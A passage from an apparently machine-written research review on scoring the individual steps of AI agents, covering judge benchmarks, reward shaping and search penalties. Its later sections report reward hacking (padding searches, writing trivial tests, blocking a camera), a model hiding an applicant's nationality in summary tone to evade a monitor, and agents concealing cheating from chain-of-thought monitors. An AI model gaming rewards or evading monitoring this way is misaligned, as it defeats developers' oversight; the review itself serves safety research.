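| Value of the next action (0.40 without a plan, then 0.60 or 0.30) | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Checklist of four subgoals, strict judge | 0 | 0 |
| Checklist of four subgoals, lenient judge | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Order of work | +0.10 | +0.10 |

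The first two methods score the correct plan higher, although the rollout scores each have a standard error of about 0.23. The checklist gives both plans the same score until the agent acts on them, because its subgoals, such as finding the cause and adding a test, fit both. Scoring the order of work gives each plan 0.10 because the agent now runs a test before its first edit. It had already searched and read enough to earn the points for exploration, and it would have tested its edit anyway.

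Rollouts and next-action values can also disagree. Suppose the agent has found the faulty conversion and is about to correct it. It writes a plan to make that edit and then fix the same mistake in the code that exports appointments. The next action is the same with or without the plan, so comparing next actions gives the plan no credit. But if the tests also cover exporting and the agent would otherwise have forgotten the export code, the plan turns a failure into a success, so rollouts would give it nearly full credit.

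## How well step scores agree with human labels and outcomes

Nobody knows the true value of a real agent's steps, so researchers have to check scoring models indirectly. Some compare the scores with human labels of the steps, and others look at whether attempts with higher scores succeed more often.

### Labels from people

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. The trajectories come from five models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, that each attempted the same 200 tasks. Half the tasks come from HotpotQA and GAIA, where the agent searches for the answer to a question. The other half come from BFCL and τ²-Bench, where the agent calls tools over several turns, for example to serve a customer.

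| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct and effective | Calling a tool correctly, finding information that reduces uncertainty about the task, correcting an earlier mistake |
| 0 | Neutral or exploratory | Opening a valid link that returns an error, writing a partial plan with no new insight |
| −1 | Incorrect or harmful | Misreading a result, inventing evidence, repeating a failed action without changing anything |

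After an error, later steps that depend on it also get −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or starts on something unrelated.

Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1 percent of the steps. Both could see labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. As a check, a separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels, and 84.1 percent of its labels matched the original annotators' labels.

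### What an estimator would learn from these labels

A search that reduces uncertainty is labeled +1 even though it completes no visible part of the task, so the labels avoid the main fault of the general prompt in SWE-Search. But a reasonable search that finds little is labeled 0, so the label depends partly on what the search returns. The definitions are also somewhat ambiguous, because a well-aimed search with an empty result fits both +1 (a correct tool call) and 0 (a step with little effect).

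This causes a problem when an estimator trained to predict the labels has to score actions before their results are known. Suppose the calendar agent can either open a file that the bug report mentions or search the time zone code. Annotators would nearly always give opening the file +1, but it raises the chance of success by only 0.02. The search reveals the cause of the bug 30 percent of the time. When it does, it gets +1 and raises the chance of success by 0.5. Otherwise, it gets 0 and leaves that chance unchanged.

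| Action | Average label | Average gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file in the bug report | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Search the time zone code | 0.3 | 0.15 |

An estimator that matched the labels perfectly would choose the file. The labels record how reliably a step helps but not how much. As an extreme case, the scoring models are instructed to give +1 to an agent that opens the conversation with a greeting.

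The rule about dependent errors makes the labels differ more from advantage. Suppose the calendar agent misreads the date-formatting function and wrongly blames the printing code, then makes four careful searches of the printing code. All five steps get −1. But the chance of success fell only at the misreading, and the four searches have advantages of about zero if the agent would usually make them in that position. To predict the searches' labels, an estimator has to find the earlier mistake in the history, because the queries themselves are well written.

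Fan and colleagues trained a model to match the labels on 800 trajectories, which raised its agreement with the annotators on the other 200 from 55.3 to 74.6 percent. They did not test whether the trained model made an agent more successful. Such a model may also imitate the distribution of scores in its training data without learning to judge steps. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) saw this in *One Model to Critique Them All* when they trained a model to score single tool calls. It did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they trained it to compare pairs of responses instead.

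### How closely language models match the annotators

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. Step accuracy is the share of steps that the model labels the same way as the annotators. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories where the model places the first error (a label of −1) at the same step as the annotators, or correctly finds no error.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
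|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with thinking (best) | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with thinking (best open-source model) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (weakest) | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The best judge's step accuracy is close to the 84.1 percent that the separate group of annotators achieved. The benchmark's statistics imply that a judge that gave every step the label +1 would be right on roughly 63 percent of steps, and eight of the 20 models scored lower than that. Stronger models have come out since, so current judges may do better.

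Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini and the larger Qwen model and found that both gave +1 too often, whatever the correct label was. Qwen did so more often, which accounts for most of its lower accuracy. A benchmark with few errors can hide this bias. In *SeekJudge* (2026), people labelled about 5,000 steps by agents that operate a computer, and only about 500 were errors. A judge that approved every step would be about 90 percent accurate without finding any errors, so *SeekJudge* reports an F1 score for the error steps.

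Both judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they most often mislabeled as +1. Fan and colleagues describe three kinds of searching that judges confuse: acceptable exploration (0), redundant attempts (−1) and a thorough search that the task requires (+1). Telling them apart may require information from outside the step, such as whether the agent later uses what it found or whether another action would have worked just as well.

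The judges would probably be less accurate during a software repair than in this test, for two reasons. They see the complete trajectory when they label its steps, although their instructions tell them to avoid hindsight. PRInTS, by contrast, has to score a search before it runs. The test trajectories are also short, averaging 3 to 16 steps depending on the dataset and the outcome. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each dataset, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

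### Choosing an attempt by its step labels

The same study tested whether the judges' labels help choose the best of eight attempts at a GAIA question. One method takes the first attempt that the judge labels successful. Another takes the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps. A third combines the two, using the judge's verdicts on success to narrow down the attempts and the step labels to choose among those left.

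| Judge | Verdict on the outcome | Share of +1 steps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Combining the step labels with the verdict gave better results than the verdict alone for every judge. But only three of the combined results beat a majority vote over the eight answers, which needs no judge and was right 49.1 percent of the time. Always choosing a correct attempt when there was one would have reached 77.4 percent. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so the 64.2 percent result would be only four questions ahead of the same judge's verdicts alone.

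For all five judges, counting the +1 steps worked less well than taking their share, probably because a count favours long attempts. The share can also mislead when the attempts come from different agents. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make further mistakes.

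The rule about dependent errors seems to help here. When the judges labelled each step on its own merits instead, the combined method fell from 64.2 to 50.9 percent with the thinking version of DeepSeek and from 58.5 to 52.8 percent with Gemini. It rose from 49.1 to 52.8 percent with the non-thinking version of DeepSeek, which may have been worse at following the consequences of an error. Penalizing one mistake several times makes sense for rejecting a whole attempt, but less sense for deciding which step to blame.

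### Telling a correct action from an incorrect one

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a scoring model the history of a task and two possible next actions, and the model has to pick the correct one. This avoids having to define what counts as neutral. The benchmark has nearly 1,000 such pairs from four sets of tool-using tasks.

To make some of the pairs, the researchers followed a reference solution up to some step and had a model propose a different action. For others, they let an agent attempt the whole task, and if it failed, a language model found the first mistake and wrote a correction. Three language models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. People checked only a sample of the results and agreed with 96 of 100.

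In one pair, the agent has to copy files into a backup folder using a tool that works only on files in the current folder. The correct action is to change to the right folder first, while the incorrect action tries to copy the files straight away. A judge that looks for visible progress would probably choose the incorrect action, because the correct one doesn't copy anything.

Random guessing would be right half the time. The last two columns separate BFCL from the other three sets of tasks because its results are so different.

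| Scoring model | All four sets | BFCL | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 75.1% | 45.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 44.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2% | 40.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.0% | 35.2% | 72.3% |
| Llemma-7B (a process reward model for mathematics) | 52.8% | 45.0% | 55.5% |
| Web-Shepherd (a process reward model for web agents) | 49.2% | 37.5% | 53.1% |
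| ToolPRM-GRPO (trained for tool use) | 78.6% | 86.4% | 76.0% |

Process reward models for mathematics and the web performed close to chance, so training to score steps in one field does not seem to help in another. ToolPRM-GRPO had the highest overall average, with only 4 billion parameters. Its lead comes entirely from BFCL, and Li and colleagues had trained it on other examples from BFCL and ToolSandbox. On the remaining sets, the three large general models scored about eight points higher.

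On BFCL, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku chose the action labelled correct less than half of the time, even though they were two of the three models that had voted on the labels. The paper does not explain this, but one possible reason is that the models were given the intended answer when they voted, and approving it was easier than picking it out. Until someone checks more of these labels by hand, the scores on the other three sets are a better guide.

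Li and colleagues also used the models to choose the best of eight samples on two of the sets. Models with higher accuracy on the benchmark improved the results more, and those below 50 percent often made them worse. This is some evidence that recognising correct actions helps an agent succeed, at least on tasks of the same kind as those in the benchmark.

### Shorter attempts but no more repairs

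A scoring model can change how an agent works without making it more successful. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) trained a model on more than 15,000 examples to score the steps of coding agents. The labels came from rules rather than people. A step earned credit for running without errors, opening relevant files, changing the right file, doing well on tests and not repeating earlier actions. It also received a discounted share of the credit for later steps.

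The trained model then chose among the actions proposed by mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. All the agents compared ran on GPT-5 mini.

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Average steps | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 57% | 15.2 | $0.029 |
| mini-SWE-agent with step scores | 51% | 12.2 | $0.053 |
| SWE-Search | 31% | not reported | $0.274 |

With guidance from the scores, the agent's attempts were 20 percent shorter, but it fixed six fewer bugs. The experiment gives no sign that the scores helped, though it doesn't prove that they did harm, because a difference of six in 100 bugs could be chance. The shorter attempts weren't cheaper either, presumably because the agent had to propose several actions at every step. SWE-Search did much worse than both, but Dihan and Khan give no details of its settings, so its result is only weak evidence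 about tree search in general.

The average step score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.489 for bugs the agent fixed and 0.482 for bugs it did not. The scoring model had learned to recognise behaviour that looks sensible, such as opening relevant files, and the agent behaved that way about equally often whether it succeeded or failed. Dihan and Khan conclude that such behaviour is easier to model than the correctness of a repair.

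### Predicting the outcome of an unfinished repair

*Before the Rollout Ends*, by Yao and colleagues, scores groups of unfinished repairs with a shared rubric and tests how early a score can predict the result. Yao and colleagues point out that the accuracy of a single prediction can't be measured directly. If an attempt is predicted to have a 0.6 chance of success and the agent finishes it once, the result is a success or a failure, and neither shows whether 0.6 was right. So they used the scores to choose one of eight attempts after a fixed number of steps, let the agent finish it, and counted the successful repairs.

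The comparison method was OpenHands Critic, a value estimator trained on the outcomes of other coding attempts. The table gives the share of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified that the chosen attempts fixed.

| Steps seen | Nemotron 3 Ultra, rubrics | Nemotron 3 Ultra, critic | Qwen 3.6 27B, rubrics | Qwen 3.6 27B, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% | 64.2% |
| 40 | 65.2% | 58.4% | 70.2% | 64.0% |
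| 60 | 67.6% | 60.4% | 71.4% | 63.4% |
| 80 | 67.6% | 59.6% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| Random choice | 58.6% | 58.6% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Choosing among the eight attempts by rubric score after 20 steps did four to six points better than choosing at random. This comparison is the cleanest because they all start from scratch. In later rounds, the program continues from the attempts that scored well, so part of the further gain comes from having better attempts to choose from. Yao and colleagues think early prediction works because agents rarely give up a wrong idea about the cause of a bug, though they often correct smaller mistakes.

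Although the critic was trained on real outcomes, it did hardly better than chance at any point. Yao and colleagues suggest that trained estimators perform poorly on agents and set-ups that differ from those in their training data. Training on outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores will predict outcomes for a new agent.

How many of the relevant files an agent has explored only weakly predicts whether its repair will succeed. The researchers took one attempt by Qwen 3.5 9B at each of the 500 bugs and measured what share of the files in the developers' own repair the agent had touched so far. As a predictor of success, this share never reached an AUROC above 0.608, where random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a random successful attempt ranks above a random failed one. Theiupper limit was low because failed attempts often open the right files too. This may help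 explain why Dihan and Khan's scores, which reward opening relevant files, barely differed between success and failure.

In the same attempts, the median agent made its first edit at step 22 and first tested an edit at step 28. Yao and colleagues trained agents on rubric scores for the first 10, 20, 30 or 40 steps, and these agents fixed 48.1, 48.3, 49.8 and 52.7 percent of the test bugs, respectively. The scores thus became more useful once they covered some editing and testing. This is a problem for scoring searches by how well they predict success, because most searches happen before that point.

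The method also depends heavily on comparing attempts at the same stage. When the judge scored single attempts by Nemotron 3 Ultra every 10 steps, the average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final results were the same. Treated as probabilities, the scores had an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.755 at step 10 and 3.514 at step 100, both worse than the 0.69 from answering "50 percent" every time. The judge seems to have treated a longer record of work as a sign of success. Yao and colleagues therefore advise against using these scores to compare different points in one attempt, which scoring a single step requires.

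### Why the two tests can disagree

A scoring model could match the annotators on every step and still predict success poorly. In τ²-Bench, agents often work correctly for many steps and then break a policy or misunderstand a new request. Perfect labels for the first half of such an attempt would mostly be +1, as they would in a successful attempt. In failed attempts at BFCL tasks, annotators marked 64 percent of steps as correct. The labels also don't reflect what the agent can do with its findings, so a search can earn +1 even if every rollout after it fails.

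An estimator can also predict outcomes well but score individual steps badly. Suppose an agent fixes 90 of 100 easy bugs and 10 of 100 hard ones, and an estimator gives every step on an easy bug 0.9 and every step on a hard bug 0.1. Its scores are perfectly calibrated. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, it ranks the successful one higher 81 percent of the time and lower 1 percent of the time. But it gives a good search and a harmful edit in the same attempt the same score, so it would do badly on AgentProcessBench.

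Comparing attempts at the same bug removes the effect of difficulty. Yao and colleagues did this in their experiments, and so did SWE-Search. In SWE-Search, choosing a patch by its average step score yielded a correct one 73 percent of the time when there was one. Such comparisons show only that the overall score is informative. The step scores could still be accurate for edits and useless for searches.

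Yao and colleagues compared rubric scores for the first 40 steps with final test results during training. In 60.9 percent of 21,938 pairs of attempts, the attempt with the higher score did better on the tests. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes by the judge. Some comes from what the agent did after step 40, which the judge couldn't see, and from useful work that didn't improve the test results.

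Fan and colleagues found that judges with higher step accuracy were also better at telling whether a complete attempt had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 models. This does not show that either test can replace the other, because stronger models are better at most things, which would produce such a correlation even if the two skills had little in common. Some models with nearly the same outcome accuracy differed considerably in step accuracy.

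Outcomes are also an imperfect standard, because an agent can pass the tests after working badly. *AgentLens* (2026) calls this a "lucky pass" and evaluates how coding agents reached their results. Human labels are better for finding lucky passes, but outcomes are a better check on whether a score estimates value accurately.

### Accuracy for searches, plans and edits

None of these benchmarks reports accuracy separately for searching, planning and editing, a comparison that would test SWE-Search's separate prompts. AgentProcessBench and ToolPRMBench divide their results by dataset instead. A dataset such as HotpotQA consists largely of searches, but its score also includes the final answers.

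*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes a benchmark in which language models judge whether each of 3,000 agent decisions is critical, exploratory or noisy. It reports accuracy separately for web search, terminal work and software engineering. These are kinds of task rather than kinds of step, so the software engineering figure can also include decisions about searching and planning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the labels and GPT-5.6 Sol checked them, so a high score means that a judge agrees with other language models. All the decisions come from attempts that succeeded or scored highly, so the benchmark doesn't test how judges classify sensible searches in failed attempts.

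Yao and colleagues sorted their generated criteria by stage of work. Exploration and diagnosis carried 22.5 percent of the weight, implementation and editing 48.2 percent, and validation 29.0 percent. They did not measure which stage's criteria best predicted success. Tian and colleagues' rubric scores for search agents separated correct from wrong attempts much better at the final answer than at the searches. A single accuracy figure for a whole coding attempt may well hide a similar gap.

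AgentProcessBench's data are public, so someone could sort its steps by type and recalculate the judges' accuracy for each type. That would give a figure for searches but not for repairs to a large codebase, which the benchmark doesn't include. Plans would be even harder to assess because the benchmark's label definitions mention them only to say that a partial plan that adds no new insight is neutral. Annotators would first need a rule for when a plan deserves +1.

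## What happens when step scores are used as training rewards

An estimator that overrates broad searches does limited harm if a program uses it only to choose among finished attempts. The program sometimes picks the wrong attempt, but the agent works on the next bug the same way. In training, the program changes the agent after every batch to make highly scored steps more common. The agent then makes more broad searches, whether or not they lead to repairs. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not want.

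### Ten searches and a failure

Suppose the developers of the calendar agent want it to search before it edits. They keep the final reward of 1 for passing the tests and add 0.1 for each search that a judge rates as relevant.

| Attempt | Search bonus | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits at once and passes | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Searches once and passes | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Searches ten times and fails | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

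In training, the ten searches followed by a failure earn the same reward as the immediate repair, and with an eleventh search the failure would earn more. More generally, another search raises the expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of success by less than 0.1. Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of success, and each additional search lowers that chance by 0.05 because it uses up steps. After 12 searches, the agent can no longer repair the bug, but its expected reward has risen from 0.6 to 1.2.

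Reducing the bonus helps less than expected because many training methods, such as IGPO, rescale rewards within each group of attempts. If four attempts at a hard bug all fail, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 searches, their scaled rewards are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001 per search. On bugs it can't fix yet, the agent therefore learns only from the number of searches.

### Bonuses that cancel out

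There is a way to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked it out for reinforcement learning in general. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write their added reward for moving from state s to state s′ as

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent's reward increases by the potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves.

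Without discounting (γ = 1), the added rewards over an attempt with T steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the added rewards are summed over the task, every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero once the task is over, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. The action value of every action in a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The same holds with discounting, as long as the formula uses the same γ as training.

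Suppose the calendar agent's potential starts at 0.2, rises to 0.6 when a search finds the faulty function and to 0.7 after the agent's edit, and drops to 0 when the task ends. The added rewards are +0.4, +0.1 and −0.7, which sum to −0.2. If the agent runs ten searches and fails, its total is also −0.2. An immediate success earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is again one point more than the failure.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best. They traced some well-known failures of step rewards to these other kinds of reward, and showed how to build potentials from subgoals or the distance to the goal.

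The guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't cover how fast the agent finds it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based rewards have the same effect as using the potentials as the initial estimates of action value. A good potential therefore gives the agent a good first guess, and the agent can correct a bad guess through experience.

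### Which step rewards meet the conditions

Few of the step scores used for agents cancel completely.

| Step reward | Does it cancel? |
|---|---|
| 0.1 for every relevant search | No, the agent keeps every bonus |
| Web-Shepherd's checklist score, if paid at every step | No, waiting for ten steps at a score of 0.375 earns 3.75 |
| The change in the checklist score, with the final score deducted at the end | Yes |
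| IGPO's information gain | Only in part, because the agent keeps the final probability even if its answer is wrong |
| The change in estimated value, with the real outcome as the last value | It leaves R − V(s₀), which favours the same attempts as R |

ARCO takes a different route to a similar result, since it trains its scores to add up to the outcome.

The deduction at the end matters most. An agent's state includes its history, so a developer could define the potential as 0.1 times the number of searches so far. Each search then adds 0.1 to the reward, as it did with the harmful bonus, but the deduction removes the total when the task ends, so an agent that searches ten times and fails gets zero reward overall.

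A language model's estimate can be badly wrong without doing lasting harm, because the potential can be any function. Suppose a model with a general prompt scores the start of the repair 0, the state after a good search −0.2 and the state after the edit 0.4. The agent loses 0.2 for the search but gains 0.6 for the edit, so it recovers the loss one step later. With limited training, though, an agent that loses points for its first searches may stop searching before it reaches an edit and learns that searches lead to later gains. The losses and gains still cancel when searching and editing have separate prompts, as long as each state gets one number.

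When the agent leaves a state, the program does have to subtract the same score it added on arrival. Because a prompted model's scores vary from call to call, the program should store the first score and reuse it. Random differences between calls would average out, but systematic ones would not. If a system writes new criteria at every step and rescores the old state under them, the program could add 0.6 on arrival and subtract only 0.5 on departure. The agent would then gain an unearned 0.1 per step, as with the search bonus.

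An estimator can also change during training without causing this problem, as long as one version scores all the attempts in a group from start to finish. Every attempt then loses the same Φ(s₀), which cancels out when the attempts are compared. Some common training operations break this cancellation. For example, if a program subtracts the group's average from every step reward, it subtracts that average more times from attempts with more steps.

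### Agents that search too much or too little

Agents can also learn to search too much without step rewards. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions, rewarding only its final answers. By training step 50, it searched on nearly every question, including ones it could answer from memory. The share of searches made after it had enough evidence rose to about 50 percent. Searching often helped and the reward didn't penalize it, so the agent had no incentive to stop.

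Methods that reward individual searches do not seem to fix this. The table shows average accuracy and searches per question across seven question sets, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. HiPRAG, like StepSearch, rewards useful searches and penalises unnecessary ones.

| Method | Accuracy, 3 billion parameters | Searches | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (final answer only) | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
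| StepSearch | 38.7% | 1.69 | 47.6% | 1.69 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

The agents trained with step rewards searched more than the one trained without them. The methods also differ in other ways, so the step rewards may not have caused the extra searches. In three of the four cases, the extra searches came with higher accuracy.

When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for each search as a remedy, the agent stopped making searches that it needed. Its accuracy fell below that of the agent trained without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust as the agent's need to search changes. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300.

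SAAS therefore has the current agent attempt each question several times with search and several times without it. If enough attempts succeed without search, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If none does but some succeed with search, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. It penalizes an attempt only if the answer is fully correct, so skipping searches can't raise the reward for a wrong answer. The penalties start only after accuracy has stopped improving. One weakness is that a lucky attempt can set the limit too low. If a question usually takes three searches and one attempt finds the answer in a single search, SAAS treats two of the usual three as redundant.

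Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, dealt with excess tool calls by leaving some room for exploration. Their agents work with 20 simulated services, such as banking and email, and earn a reward for covering the steps of a reference solution. This reward encourages extra calls, since each one is another chance to match a step. If the reference solution has n calls, the agent gets a budget of

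B = n + ⌈0.5n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The penalty for going over it is

−0.5 × max(0, calls − B) / B

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so the agent can make two exploratory calls without penalty. Making nine calls incurs a penalty of −0.25, which has a weight of 0.15 and so lowers the total reward by only about 0.04. Covering one more of the four reference steps adds 0.125. If the other parts of the reward stay the same, going three calls over budget raises the total only if the extra calls complete a missing step.

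The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B without the penalty and with a budget that allowed no extra calls. Besides BFCL and τ²-Bench, they used T-Eval, which tests separate skills such as planning.

| Penalty | BFCL | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with room for extra calls | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget equal to the reference solution | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

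On the first two benchmarks, the strict budget did worse than no penalty at all, which fits the collapse that Tang and colleagues saw. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Abdelaziz and colleagues used a different model to generate the training data, the BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, almost as much as with the strict budget, and they describe that result as within noise. The method also needs a reference solution to set the budget, which isn't available for a new bug.

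Agents can also repeat themselves to earn a reward. *SAGE* (2025) trained an agent to rewrite search queries and rewarded it for the quality of the results. The original queries already returned good results, so the agent copied them. *SAGE* then penalized exact copies, but a trivial change in wording would avoid the penalty. A redundancy label like Fathom-DeepResearch's could also catch reworded copies.

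A scorer that reads an agent's account of its work can reward unsupported claims. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an agent to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each whole investigation separately, the agent learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. It worked better to have a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep the agent from raising false alarms.

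Most of the evidence on search agents comes from short tasks. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that methods such as SmartSearch have not been tested on questions that take dozens of searches, where step rewards can add up over more steps.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

With potential-based rewards, a scoring model's mistakes are harmless because the final reward still determines what the agent is trained to do. This doesn't help if the final reward is wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes almost the opposite. It trains each step only on the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, so what actually happens afterwards doesn't change the step's credit.

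In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose actions that maximise the sum of present and future rewards. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. This is the same as setting the discount factor to zero. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step as it comes.

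MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. Suppose the calendar agent writes its own tests before it repairs the bug. It could write tests that are correct but so simple that any patch passes. Ordinary training would reinforce writing weak tests because success follows, so the agent would write them more often. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends only on the overseer's judgment of them.

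Farquhar and colleagues tested almost this situation with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem, and a language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct but not how much they covered. Gemini then wrote code, which was graded by how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. When trained using MONA with the same rewards, the model earned less during training but wrote code that did better on the separate tests.

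In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the difference in tone influenced the loan decision. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

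The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn twice the reward. The agent learned to do this when it was trained to optimize over enough steps, but not when it was trained to optimize only one step at a time. The researchers then added random errors to the overseer's judgments. When the errors were large, the one-step agent performed the task less reliably, and good results required optimizing over several steps. Some intermediate settings still worked well without any reward hacking.

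### What MONA costs

A MONA agent doesn't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance. Because of this limitation, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

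A more ordinary example is an overseer that undervalues searches. If it rates the calendar agent's first search at 0.3 instead of the true 0.6, and correctly rates the immediate edit at 0.4, MONA trains the agent to edit, and later failures will not correct this. Under ordinary training, the agent would eventually learn that searching works better, and adding potential-based rewards would not prevent that. If the overseer used a prompt like the general one in SWE-Search, a MONA agent would probably stop searching.

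Checking the overseer's judgments against rollouts could improve them, but it brings back the problem. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan experiment on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. They therefore rule out step labels made from observed outcomes, which excludes most of the trained value estimators for agents. They expect the best choice will often be an overseer that predicts an action's value without seeing what the agent does next.

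MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that returns the expected output for each test. An agent can also gain by making a single step look better to the overseer than it is.

### Whether the scorer should read the agent's reasoning

Suppose the calendar agent searches the printing code while looking for a bug in the on-screen calendar. A judge that sees only the query might give the search 0.3 because it looks irrelevant. In its reasoning, the agent explains that printed calendars show the right dates, so comparing the two should expose the fault. A judge that reads this explanation might give the search 0.8. PRInTS's scoring model reads the reasoning to get this kind of information, which is reasonable when a program uses the score only to choose the next step.

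In training, the agent can earn the extra 0.5 by attaching a similar explanation to any search. It will probably learn to do this first, because writing a better explanation is easier than finding a better query. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step hacks more likely.

Rewarding the reasoning may also make it unreliable as evidence. In work from 2025, OpenAI had a monitor read a coding agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to cheat on the tests. If training rewards innocent-looking reasoning, an agent might keep cheating but stop writing about it.

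OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. Developers can still expose this reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in the training of Claude Mythos that exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected two earlier models before Anthropic noticed it.

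A model's reasoning can become less informative even when the scorer doesn't see it. In the loan experiment, the researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, so the penalty had not caused the hiding. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, which is one reason to keep testing whether monitors work throughout training.

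A developer can base the training reward on a scorer that receives only actions and results, and use a separate monitor to read the reasoning without affecting the reward. The scorer will give too low a score to some searches whose purpose is clear only from the reasoning. Plans are harder to score this way because a plan is itself reasoning, but a scorer can still compare the agent's next actions with and without the plan.
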